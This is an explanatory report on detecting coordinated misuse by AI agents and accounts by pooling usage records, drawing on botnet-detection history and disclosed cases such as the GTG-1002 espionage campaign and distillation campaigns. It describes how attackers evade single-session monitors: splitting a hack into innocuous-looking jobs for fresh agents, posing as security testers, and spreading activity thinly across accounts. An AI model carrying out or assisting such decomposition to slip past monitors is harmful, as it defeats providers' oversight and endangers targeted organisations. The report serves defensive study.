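# Detecting coordinated attacks by AI agents from pooled usage records

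## What does it mean for an attack to be invisible to every single agent?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or browsing the web, over many steps and with little human direction. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the models and give users access through accounts. One person can open many accounts or start many agents from a single account. Using many accounts or agents helps with large pieces of honest work, but also with breaking into a company's network or running a fraud.

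A campaign is a set of actions by many agents or accounts that serve one objective. Automated campaigns are older than language models. Criminals have long used botnets, which are groups of computers, accounts or agents directed by one operator, to send spam and overload websites. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) note that a conventional botnet follows the same procedure on every infected machine, so one shared signature or software patch can defeat the whole botnet at once. They expect agents that adapt at each step to lose this weakness, but they also cite early research suggesting that agents do leave some recognisable traces.

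Providers check for misuse mostly with single-context monitors, which judge one conversation or agent session at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, call such monitors structurally blind to misuse that appears only in aggregate. Usage tracing is meant to remedy this by recording what agents and accounts do and comparing the records to find patterns that none of them shows alone, as Anthropic did when it pieced together the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

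### The vocabulary

"Usage tracing" has no settled definition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by AI scientists, uses "tracing usage patterns" to mean collecting data on how people access, download and interact with advanced models, so that providers can learn about impacts and risks. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), keeps the phrase for studying the spread and effects of AI. It covers the search for malicious users separately, under "user monitoring", and mentions that they can use multiple accounts to evade detection. It discusses monitoring of cloud computing under another heading. Detecting a coordinated attack can draw on usage tracing, user monitoring and cloud monitoring.

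Security researchers more often use the term "stateful monitoring". A stateful monitor keeps information about earlier requests and uses it to assess the current one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an early version that looked for clusters of harmful inputs across seemingly independent conversations. Attackers could still often evade it by splitting up their requests. A cross-account monitor is a stateful monitor that assesses related sessions from different accounts together. Account linking is the narrower task of identifying which accounts belong to the same person or group.

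Post-deployment monitoring is a much wider term. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses it for information about which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and social effects follow. The term covers biased screening of job applicants as well as hacking.

### Why one record can look harmless

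An attacker may divide a task among several accounts. Suppose one account asks for a program that lists the machines on a network, another asks for a script that checks whether a password works, and a third asks for code that compresses files and uploads them. Honest engineers send all of these requests every day, but one person could use the three programs together to break into a network and steal files. If an honest engineer might have sent a request word for word, reading it more carefully will not show whether it is part of an attack.

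Brown and colleagues built an attack of this kind and measured how often a monitor detected it. A supervising model, gpt-oss-120b, divided a hacking exercise among agents running on a stronger model, gpt-5.2, each with a fresh conversation. On a difficult set of exercises, the supervisor solved none by itself in a standard set-up but 36.7 to 40 per cent with its helpers, so the attack could still succeed when the work was divided. At modest false-alarm rates, a single-context monitor caught practically every attack that kept its divided steps inside one conversation, but only about 20 per cent of those that distributed the steps across conversations. The distributed attacks were therefore only partly invisible to this monitor, which was a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and a stronger one might catch more of them.

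An attacker can also hide by spreading the activity across many accounts. An account that tries two passwords looks like a forgetful customer, but ten thousand accounts that try two passwords each are an attack on the login page. The agents don't need to divide the labour. They can all do the same thing, because the harm comes from the total. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of agents that move data or money rapidly between organisations. One agent may be no problem, but vast numbers of them could bring down a server or a market. Limiting each account's activity does little against this, because the attacker can add accounts until each one stays below the limit.

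The agent may also not know what its output is for. In the attack that Brown and colleagues built, the supervisor described each piece of work as ordinary engineering, stored the results in a database and combined them itself. The helpers had no harmful plan to refuse, and their reasoning contained no plan for a monitor to find.

An agent's ignorance of the plan and the division of the task often occur together, but either can occur alone. An agent that knows the whole plan and carries out one small step may reveal the plan in its written reasoning. An agent can also carry out an entire break-in while believing that the owner has asked for a security test. Comparing the contents of different sessions helps detect a divided task, while counting helps detect a large volume of activity that is spread thinly. When agents do not know the plan, it is important to learn where their outputs go.

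### Four places to watch from

An agent's activity leaves records with its operator, the model provider, the service it acts on, and the network or cloud host that carries its traffic.

The operator, the person or firm that runs the agents, has the fullest view. It can know the objective, each agent's instructions and the results, even when the agents use models from several providers. But in a deliberate attack, the operator is the attacker and will share nothing. Operators' records are therefore useful mainly when an honest company's agents start to act together in ways the company did not intend. Even those records can have gaps, because agents can start other agents, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had a method for telling when an agent had done so.

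A model provider can see everything that goes into and comes out of its model. It also has metadata, such as times, network addresses and payment details. But it may not keep any of this data. Chan and colleagues observe that some cloud providers promise business customers not to log their inputs and outputs, though the providers may still screen them as they pass through. The provider does not see what users do with the answers, or requests sent to its competitors.

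That second gap can be large. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jones and colleagues used two models, Llama 70B and Claude 3 Opus, to produce malicious code. Dividing the work between the models succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they worked alone. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current safeguards, but defenders still face the obstacle that each company holds only part of the exchange.

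If the attacker runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on privately owned hardware, no provider is involved. Stein and colleagues expect usage data to be hard to collect at scale in that case because there would be many small hosts.

The service an agent acts on, such as a bank, an online shop or a company's login server, sees what the agent does there, which the provider may know only from the agent's side of the exchange. The service does not see the instructions behind the action or what the same campaign is doing elsewhere. How much it can learn also depends on the attack. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the target determines where a malicious agent touches the outside world, so the owner of an exposed interface has contact with an agent that probes it, while the victim of a disinformation campaign may have no contact with the agents at all. The service may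 not even know that its visitor is an agent unless the visitor carries an agent identifier, a verifiable credential showing which agent is acting and who is responsible for it.

Network operators and cloud hosts can see connections, timing, traffic volumes and computing use, but usually not the content. Chan and colleagues suggest that a cloud host would notice large deployments of agents because they consume so many resources. Small deployments are easier to miss. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on company computers, lists the ways an agent can reach its model: directly through the provider, through a cloud reseller, through an aggregator that offers hundreds of models at one address, through a relay at an arbitrary address, or on the same machine, with no outside traffic. Most agents let the user switch between these routes by changing one setting. A rule that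 flags traffic to well-known providers will therefore miss some agents, and an operator who sees traffic to an aggregator cannot tell which company's model the agent is using.

It may not be possible to tell agents from people at this level. A software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public traces might reveal AI systems that have escaped control, called the attempt futile because agents increasingly use the same devices and interfaces as humans. The study still counts round-the-clock activity as a useful anomaly. The engineer's objection is less serious for coordinated attacks, because a defender who can show that five hundred visitors are working together has learnt most of what matters, whether they are software or people.

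No organisation occupies all of these positions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a platform operator sitting between agents can map their interactions, but that open environments have no such platform. By default, then, nobody is positioned to watch these interactions or responsible for doing so. Methods for combining partial views from several organisations exist but are at an early stage.

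### A worked example

Simple arithmetic with two measures shows why pooling records is attractive and why it is hard. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A more sensitive alarm increases both, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. The unit counted also matters. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as detected if their monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they calculate false positives as a share of harmless conversations.

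Suppose a monitor gives every account a suspicion score. The scores of harmless accounts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. An attacker controls 1,000 accounts, and the attack raises their scores by 0.2 on average, which is small compared with the usual differences between users.

A test on a single account with a 1% false-positive rate raises an alarm when the account's score exceeds 2.33. An attacking account exceeds that limit about 1.7% of the time. If 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts are attacking, its investigators can expect about 17 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

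Now suppose the provider somehow knows which 1,000 accounts to examine and adds up their scores. The shifts add up to 1,000 × 0.2 = 200. The random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √1,000, or about 31.6. The attack therefore moves the total by 200 / 31.6 = 6.3 standard deviations, and a test with the same 1% false-positive rate almost always detects it.

Without that knowledge, the provider might add up the scores of all 100,000 accounts. The attack still adds 200 to the total, but the standard deviation of the total grows to about 316. The shift is now 0.63 standard deviations, and the detection rate is about 4.5%. In general, if a group of *n* accounts contains *k* attackers, each of whom shifts the score by *d*, the attack shifts the total by *kd*/√*n* standard deviations.

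| Accounts whose scores the provider adds up | Shift in standard deviations | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 100 attackers and nobody else | 2.0 | 37% |
| 1,000 attackers and nobody else | 6.3 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 attackers and 9,000 others | 2.0 | 37% |
| 1,000 attackers and 99,000 others | 0.63 | 4.5% |

The calculation assumes that the accounts' random variations are independent, but those of real users are not. A new software release or a news event can make thousands of harmless people behave oddly on the same day. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of accounts lowers the detection rate for the pure group of 1,000 from near certainty to about 34%, because the shared variation doesn't cancel out. Adding more attacking accounts to the sum then hardly improves detection, since the shift can never exceed 2 standard deviations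 of the sum.

Even with independence, finding the right group is the hard part. The provider cannot test every possible group because there are far too many, and 10,000 tests on harmless groups at a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100 false alarms. It needs a reason to group particular accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that splitting an attack between groups can let it go undetected, while merging unrelated users can make them look harmful.

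One possible reason is that the accounts are asking for related things. Software can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Brown and colleagues group agent sessions in this way, on the theory that the pieces of a divided attack share subtle features because they serve the same objective.

Another is that the accounts share equipment. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a study of fraud on online platforms, examines an incident of fraudulent top-up payments in which the attackers reused the same clusters of emulators, programs that imitate separate devices, to save money. This reuse had no connection to payments and was a weak signal for each account, but it exposed the attack once the analysts grouped accounts by the infrastructure behind them.

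## How were botnets and fake-account networks found before AI agents?

Network administrators were looking for groups of machines under common control long before language models existed, and they rarely knew in advance which records to add up. Some watched the total for a whole site and looked for the machines responsible only after it changed. Others grouped machines or accounts that behaved alike and treated a large group as suspicious in itself. Both approaches work best when an attacker's machines resemble one another. They usually did, because running the same program everywhere saves effort, but language models may reduce that resemblance.

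### Password guessing spread over thousands of machines

People use Secure Shell, or SSH, to log in to distant computers, and criminals constantly try to guess its passwords. In the traditional attack, one machine guesses faster than a person can type, so a simple firewall rule stops it. *The Hail Mary Cloud And The Lessons Learned* (Hansteen, 2013) gives one that cuts off any address making more than 15 connections in five seconds.

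In November 2008 Hansteen saw in his own logs that machines in different countries were taking turns trying the same user name. A machine with a Dutch address tried to log in as "alias", a Brazilian one tried the same name about three minutes later, and a Canadian one followed. After fourteen attempts the machines moved on to "amanda". By 30 December, when they stopped partway through the alphabet, 1,193 machines had tried 6,100 user names in 29,916 attempts, all of which failed. That was about 25 attempts per machine in six weeks. Hansteen recorded seven more waves up to April 2012 and named the botnet behind them the Hail Mary Cloud. In the wave with the most machines, 5,568 machines made about four attempts each over eight weeks.

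Hansteen spent days adjusting his firewall rule but gave up because any limit strict enough to catch these machines would also have locked out legitimate users. He recognised the attack by reading the log himself, which worked because almost nobody else used that server. He notes that the same entries might have gone unnoticed on a busier one.

Haugsness (2008) had described a similar case a few weeks earlier in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*. One server received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than about 20 in an hour. The user names started at "aaa" and continued in sequence from one machine to the next, so the machines were evidently working through a single list.

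### Watching the total

In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) studied eight years of login records, from 2005 to 2012, from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US research centre with 2,243 SSH servers and 4,364 users. Nobody could read the logs by eye, and legitimate users forgot or mistyped their passwords every day. Three failed logins followed by a success could come from one of those users, or from an attacker who had made one correct guess among thousands.

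The researchers first removed the easy cases, 7,476 machines that had failed to log in to one server at least 20 times within an hour without succeeding. Then they counted the failures in each successive batch of 100 password logins, whoever had made them. They used batches rather than hours because 2 failures in 4 attempts on a quiet night mean much less than 25 in 50. The laboratory had about 500 such logins a day, or about five batches.

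Honest users failed an average of 7 logins per 100, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every login had the same independent chance of failing, the standard deviation would be √(100 × 0.07 × 0.93), about 2.55. Javed and Paxson explain that some users fail more often than others, and that one failure changes the chance of the next. They therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, in which the chance of failure itself varies. Under this distribution, 15 failures in 100 logins is 1.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 if every login had the same independent chance of failing.

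An attack that adds a few failures to each batch stays well within this variation. Javed and Paxson looked for such attacks with a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

Suppose a site expects 100 failures a day. Its administrators subtract those 100 and a further allowance of 10 from each day's count, so an ordinary day scores below zero. An attack then raises the count to 115, which would hardly justify an alarm on a single day. But each such day adds 115 − 100 − 10 = 5 to a running total, which reaches the alarm limit of 30 on day six. (In Javed and Paxson's version the total has to exceed the limit, so the alarm would come on day seven.)

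The total never falls below zero. If *x* is the day's count, *μ* the expected count and *k* the allowance, the rule is

new total = max(0, old total + *x* − *μ* − *k*).

A long quiet period therefore doesn't offset a later attack, but a quiet day during an attack does help the attacker. If only 95 failures occurred on day four, the test would subtract 15 and erase everything it had added so far. Because of the allowance, the test also mostly ignores attacks that add fewer than 10 failures a day, since they seldom push the total far from zero.

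Javed and Paxson wanted to catch attacks that added 10 failures per 100 logins, and set the allowance to half of that, a common rule of thumb. They estimated that an attacker could make about 45 guesses a day unnoticed. They then calculated, for different limits, how long the test would run before a false alarm and how quickly it would detect an attack of the chosen size.

| Limit | Average number of batches before a false alarm | The same in time, at five batches a day | Average number of batches before an attack raises an alarm |
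|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 days | 1 |
| 10 | 144 | 1 month | 3 |
| 20 | 3,720 | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 | 99,548 | 55 years | 7 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20, or from 20 to 30, makes false alarms about 26 times rarer but delays detection by only two batches, a little under half a day. Javed and Paxson chose a limit of 20, which lets the test detect an attack after about 50 guesses.

False alarms were probably more frequent than the model implies. At five batches a day, the model's rate of one false alarm per 3,720 batches comes to only about four in eight years, although Javed and Paxson write that a limit of 20 should give two a year, or 16 over the whole period. When they ran the test after removing the attackers from the records, they counted 12, three times the four that the rate implies. One possible reason is that the model treats successive batches as independent, while honest users'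 bad days may come in succession.

### From the total to the culprits

An alarm of this kind shows that something happened between two dates but not who did it. Javed and Paxson first repeated the test without the machine that had failed most often. If the alarm disappeared, a single attacker had caused it, and they set the case aside. This step eliminated about three quarters of the alarms.

For the rest, they excluded people who had merely mistyped. They treated a machine's failed login as harmless if the machine had previously logged in under that user name, or if the failed name was one letter away from one that had worked. Then they checked whether the remaining machines had tried the same servers or user names, which they call "coordination glue". They drew a diagram with a line for each attempt, linking the machine to the server or user name it had tried, and searched it for clusters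 with many lines inside and few leading out. They did this part by hand. They think some reliance on rules of thumb is almost unavoidable, because anyone who could confidently recognise a participant on its own would not have needed the total.

Javed and Paxson examined 99 periods of apparent attack and judged nine to be false alarms. In 62 of the remaining 90, the machines had a common set of target servers. In 25, they all guessed passwords for "root", the administrator's account, and the other three had no visible pattern. Javed and Paxson combined the 90 into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 machines, and wrongly included only 37 harmless ones. Two campaigns broke in, and the laboratory apparently never noticed one of them. The detection rate is unknown because nobody has a full list of the attacks that took place.

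Most of these campaigns could have been detected without comparing machines with one another. Each machine made only about two guesses per hour on any single server, too few to stand out. But many of the machines tried dozens of servers, so administrators could have caught a large share of them by adding up each machine's attempts across the whole laboratory. Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that this method would have missed. In one, 1,734 machines each made between five and six guesses an hour, spread over five servers.

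Hansteen's servers in Norway recorded that campaign too, in the autumn of 2009. The guesses there sped up, slowed down and paused in the same pattern as at the laboratory, but at a time lag. Javed and Paxson found 16 of the 35 campaigns at one or more of four other sites, where on average about 70 per cent of the attacking machines overlapped. Sites that exchanged lists of addresses could have warned one another about these campaigns, but not about one in which 88 machines tried just six user names, all valid at the laboratory, because those machines appeared at none of the other sites.

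Later researchers looked for a more direct link between the machines. In *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr reason that an attacker who uses many machines will probably install the same software on all of them to save effort, so identifying the software can link the machines.

### Comparing who talks to whom with who does what

The victim of a password-guessing attack can count the failed logins in its log, but the administrators of the network that the infected machines belong to have only the machines' traffic. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) showed how administrators could use this traffic to find infected machines without knowing what program had infected them. The method starts from two things that the machines in a botnet have in common: they take orders over some channel, and they then do similar harmful things.

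Neither similar communication nor similar activity is good evidence of a botnet alone. File-sharing programs exchange messages in much the same way as a botnet and do no harm. A botnet's machines download programs to update themselves, but everyone else downloads programs too. BotMiner therefore groups machines once by how they communicate and once by what they do, then compares the results.

BotMiner groups machines in one way by how they communicate. It summarises a day's connections between each machine and each outside address by the number of connections per hour, the number of packets per connection, the size of the packets and the speed of the data flow. Machines with similar figures go into one group even if they contact different addresses, so moving the control server to a new address does little to help a criminal avoid detection.

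BotMiner's other grouping is by activity. It records which machines scan other computers for openings, send spam, download programs or try to exploit a weakness, and groups those that do the same thing, such as scanning for the same kind of service.

It then measures the overlap by dividing the number of machines in both groups by the number in at least one. Suppose 12 machines scan for the same service, 15 have similar communications, and 9 belong to both groups. The overlap is 9 / (12 + 15 − 9) = 0.5. A machine's score is the sum of the overlaps for all the groups it belongs to, including overlaps between different kinds of harmful activity. The score is therefore higher when the same machines appear together in several groups. The prototype first discarded activity groups that contained only one machine, then considered any machine with a score above zero.

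Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007 and mixed in traffic from eight botnets, one at a time. Their detection system, BotMiner, found all eight botnets and 372 of their 374 machines. On the campus traffic alone, it wrongly flagged at most four groups of machines a day, involving at most about 1 per cent of the machines.

These results come from fairly easy tests. Five of the botnets had only four machines each and ran under controlled conditions. For the largest, with 259 machines, Gu and colleagues had a recording of the control traffic but not of the attacks, and they assumed that a monitor would have noticed the scanning.

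BotMiner also relied on botnets being repetitive, since the machines run a fixed program. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could vary the size and number of packets at random, imitate ordinary traffic or hide the orders in another channel. Machines that the operator commands separately are not a botnet by the paper's definition, and BotMiner isn't meant to find them. An operator of AI agents can easily command each agent separately. In Brown and colleagues' divided hacking exercise, the helpers had different jobs, so grouping them by activity might well have separated them.

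### Pooling logs from volunteers

BotMiner can find a botnet only if the network it monitors contains at least two of the botnet's machines. Ideally, Gu and colleagues would have placed monitors across the internet and sent the logs to one central store. DShield, a simpler system of that kind, started in November 2000 and collects firewall logs from volunteers around the world. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's *ISC History and Overview*, software removes identifying information before sending the logs, and volunteer analysts watch the database for early signs of trouble.

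The best-documented success came in March 2001 with the Lion worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. Analysts noticed a spike in traffic to port 53, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Fourteen hours later, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, they warned 200,000 people and told them where to get a program to check their machines. The attack was obvious only in the regional and global totals. The project was then called the Consensus Incident Database and worked with DShield. It was renamed the Internet Storm Center after this episode, and DShield became its main source of data. DShield reportedly also helped analysts spot the Ramen, Code Red, Leaves and SQL Snake worms early. The account of the Lion worm comes from the Center itself and includes no estimate of how much damage the warning prevented.

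Counting attempts per port is enough to detect a worm, because every copy tries the same port and the number of copies can grow within hours. The Center's analysts later saw a smaller increase of this kind from password guessing. *Brute-force SSH Attacks on the Rise* reported that more machines were probing the SSH port at a time when readers were describing slow, distributed guessing. The count supported the readers' reports but could not show which machines had a common operator.

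### Accounts that act in step

Social networks have to find groups of accounts rather than machines. Some are fake, and others belong to real people whose passwords criminals have stolen. A stolen account has real friends and a real history, so checking it on its own may reveal little.

In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe SynchroTrap, which they built and ran at Facebook and Instagram. They had noticed that accounts under common control tend to act at about the same time. For example, 450 Facebook accounts spent a week uploading photos that advertised diet pills, all from a few network addresses. On Instagram, some 7,000 accounts followed the same people in batches and were all active or idle at the same times.

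Cao and colleagues suggest that fake accounts share machines and act together for economic reasons. Machines and network addresses cost money, so an attacker runs many accounts from the same few. Customers also order a fixed number of followers or "likes" by a fixed date, so the accounts must act on the same target within a short time. An attacker could avoid both patterns, but doing so would cost money.

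SynchroTrap describes each action by its account, its time and one other detail, such as the network address it came from or the person it was aimed at. Two actions match if this detail is the same and the times are close, for example within an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If two accounts upload 20 and 25 photos from the same address in a week, and 18 from each match, their similarity is 18 / (20 + 25 − 18) = 0.67. If only two matched, it would be 2 / 43, or about 0.05.

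SynchroTrap then adds an account to a group if it is similar enough to any one member, and treats groups above a certain size as malicious. Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, or about 180 million billion pairs of accounts. That is far too many to compare, so SynchroTrap compares only accounts that have an address or a target in common.

In one month the system identified more than two million accounts and 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists at the company checked a random sample of the accounts and judged more than 99 per cent to be malicious. That figure is the system's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and it doesn't measure how many malicious accounts the system missed. Cao and colleagues accept that an attacker can escape detection by spreading actions out over time, but they argue that this limits how fast the attacker can act, even with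 an unlimited supply of accounts.

An analyst looking for propaganda can make the same comparison using web links or passages of text. The rarer the shared item, the stronger the evidence. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a platform's one million users posts a link to an obscure article on a given day. Those 100 people make 4,950 pairs, so one shared link is not evidence of coordination. But if users chose their links independently, the chance that two particular users both posted the same two articles, each this rare, would be 1 in 10 million billion. The platform has about 500 billion pairs of users, so the expected number of pairs sharing both links would be 0.00005.

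Real users don't choose links independently. Members of a club or fans of a singer post the same obscure links, often within minutes of each other when there is news. Requiring many matches over several weeks avoids flagging some of these people, but probably not the most devoted.

### What language models change

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue that language models weaken this kind of evidence. They describe detection much as above, as a search for accounts so alike that they are unlikely to be independent. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, work towards common goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

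Identical wording is the most obvious clue lost when bots use language models. Older bots copied and pasted, but a language model can write every post afresh, in the slang of the community it is addressing, so a search for identical text fails. Comparing embeddings, as Brown and colleagues do for agent sessions, may still group posts that make the same point in different words. But honest supporters of a political cause also write such posts, so the group would be weaker evidence of coordination than a thousand identical posts.

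Timing also becomes less useful. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to post at varied rhythms, which would avoid the synchrony that systems such as SynchroTrap rely on. They also expect swarms to stay inside a community for a long time and change its conversation gradually. Such a campaign has no deadline that forces its accounts to act at the same time, though sellers of fake followers still have deadlines to meet.

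A lasting persona also gives each account a convincing past, with friends, interests and earlier conversations. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a swarm learning from huge numbers of small experiments on its audience and spreading the versions that work. They warn that attackers could train swarms to reproduce the statistical pattern of a genuine grassroots movement. Orders may also become harder to trace if agents mostly adapt on the spot and only occasionally synchronise with a central point.

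Shared equipment should be a more durable clue than writing style. A language model makes text easy to produce, but it doesn't supply thousands of separate phones, network addresses or payment cards. Reusing emulators exposed the fraudsters, and better writing would not have hidden them. Attackers can buy more varied equipment, but that raises the cost of the campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues rely on existing research and present many of the harms as conditional. They do not measure how similar posts remain when language models write them, and their real examples are cruder than the swarms they fear. One, the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, publishes copies of the same articles on hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Plain text matching would expose these copies. Another, the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, relied on human staff.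 One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. It is also a reason not to assume that a network with many accounts has much influence.

Schroeder and colleagues' main technical proposal is that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Platforms would judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, not whether their posts are true. Users could choose to see labels on posts that probably come from a swarm, and could hide those posts. To keep the detectors up to date, researchers would release AI agents into artificial social networks and test whether the detectors find them. Schroeder and colleagues think these simulations may be the only way to learn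 how swarms behave, since defenders cannot inspect the attackers' systems.

Other proposals would make accounts harder to fake. Platforms could ask for cryptographic proof that a person is behind an account, or charge a symbolic fee. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts and that dissidents need anonymity. They therefore prefer schemes that let people verify themselves and still post under another name. They also suggest an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents.

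Schroeder and colleagues don't expect platforms to do all this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money. They would exclude uncooperative platforms from advertising markets or app stores, and pay nothing for views that swarms generate. But they worry that governments could use such rules to punish platforms selectively. Detectors can also flag real grassroots campaigns by mistake, since those come in sudden bursts too. The researchers therefore want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting errors.

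## Which attacks have AI companies found by comparing many accounts?

Since 2025, AI companies have published several cases in which one operator used many accounts. In the best documented of these, rival developers used networks of accounts to copy a model by collecting its answers, though the accounts were not necessarily run by agents. The best-known attack by agents is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but the company has not said how much comparing accounts helped uncover it.

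### Espionage divided into routine tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its model, Claude, to break into computer networks. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

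The operators chose the targets. Their software then used Claude to divide each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing stolen passwords, and gave the jobs to other instances of Claude. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each job looked legitimate on its own, so anyone reading one session would have seen plausible security work. The software tracked the attack and combined the results, much like the supervising model in Brown and colleagues' hacking exercise.

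Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. The amount of data Claude took in also differed greatly from the amount of text it produced, which Anthropic takes as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen files. From patterns like these, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. A monitor could have noticed all these signs in a single busy account, without comparing it with others.

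Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them, so the group had more than one. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were, how the group spread the work across them or what linked them. It also doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. The group may have given each account a different kind of job or a different target, or kept spare accounts in case of a ban. The attack would have been hard to detect from a single account only if each account did a different kind of job.

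Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a similar case. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent split the work of exploring networks among many subagents, while 13 other agents collected documents from websites on a schedule. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so that a new session could continue an earlier one. Such files might help a provider link sessions, because the same list of targets would appear in each. Anthropic says that the group's separate lines of work shared tools and infrastructure, but does not say whether the company used these to connect the accounts.

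### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers commonly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can distill a developer's model without permission by sending it many questions and saving the answers. Most of the answers are harmless individually, but the rival needs so many that the copying can be detected mainly from their total number.

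According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese AI companies obtained more than 16 million answers from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax obtained over 13 million, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers.

Anthropic's example of what one session might contain is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. An honest analyst could have written this prompt. But in a copying campaign, hundreds of accounts send variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

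Different clues linked the accounts in each campaign. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load. Similar behavior had exposed fake accounts on Facebook. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made the coordination harder to see, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the campaign against MiniMax's public product plans.

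Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A sudden switch by thousands of supposedly unrelated customers is some evidence of common control, though many honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

The resellers made linking accounts harder. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Much of the traffic from an account in the network could therefore be unrelated to the campaign. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Anthropic gives no start or end dates for the three campaigns, and doesn't say how many honest accounts its detectors flagged.

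The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Other companies' observations give the accusations some support. Anthropic writes that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect answers. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. These interests are no reason to dismiss the evidence, but Anthropic has published its conclusions rather than the underlying records.

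### Relaying the requests of real users

By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. For some of them, it gives enough figures to calculate the average activity per account. The table also includes an earlier count for Alibaba from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

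| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | 28 million | 45 | 25 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | 850 |
| Zhipu, June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | 6 |

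The averages are rough, because some accounts were probably idle while others were very busy. But some of the averages are no higher than an ordinary customer's. Moonshot's accounts averaged only six requests a day, and a programmer can easily send Claude 25.

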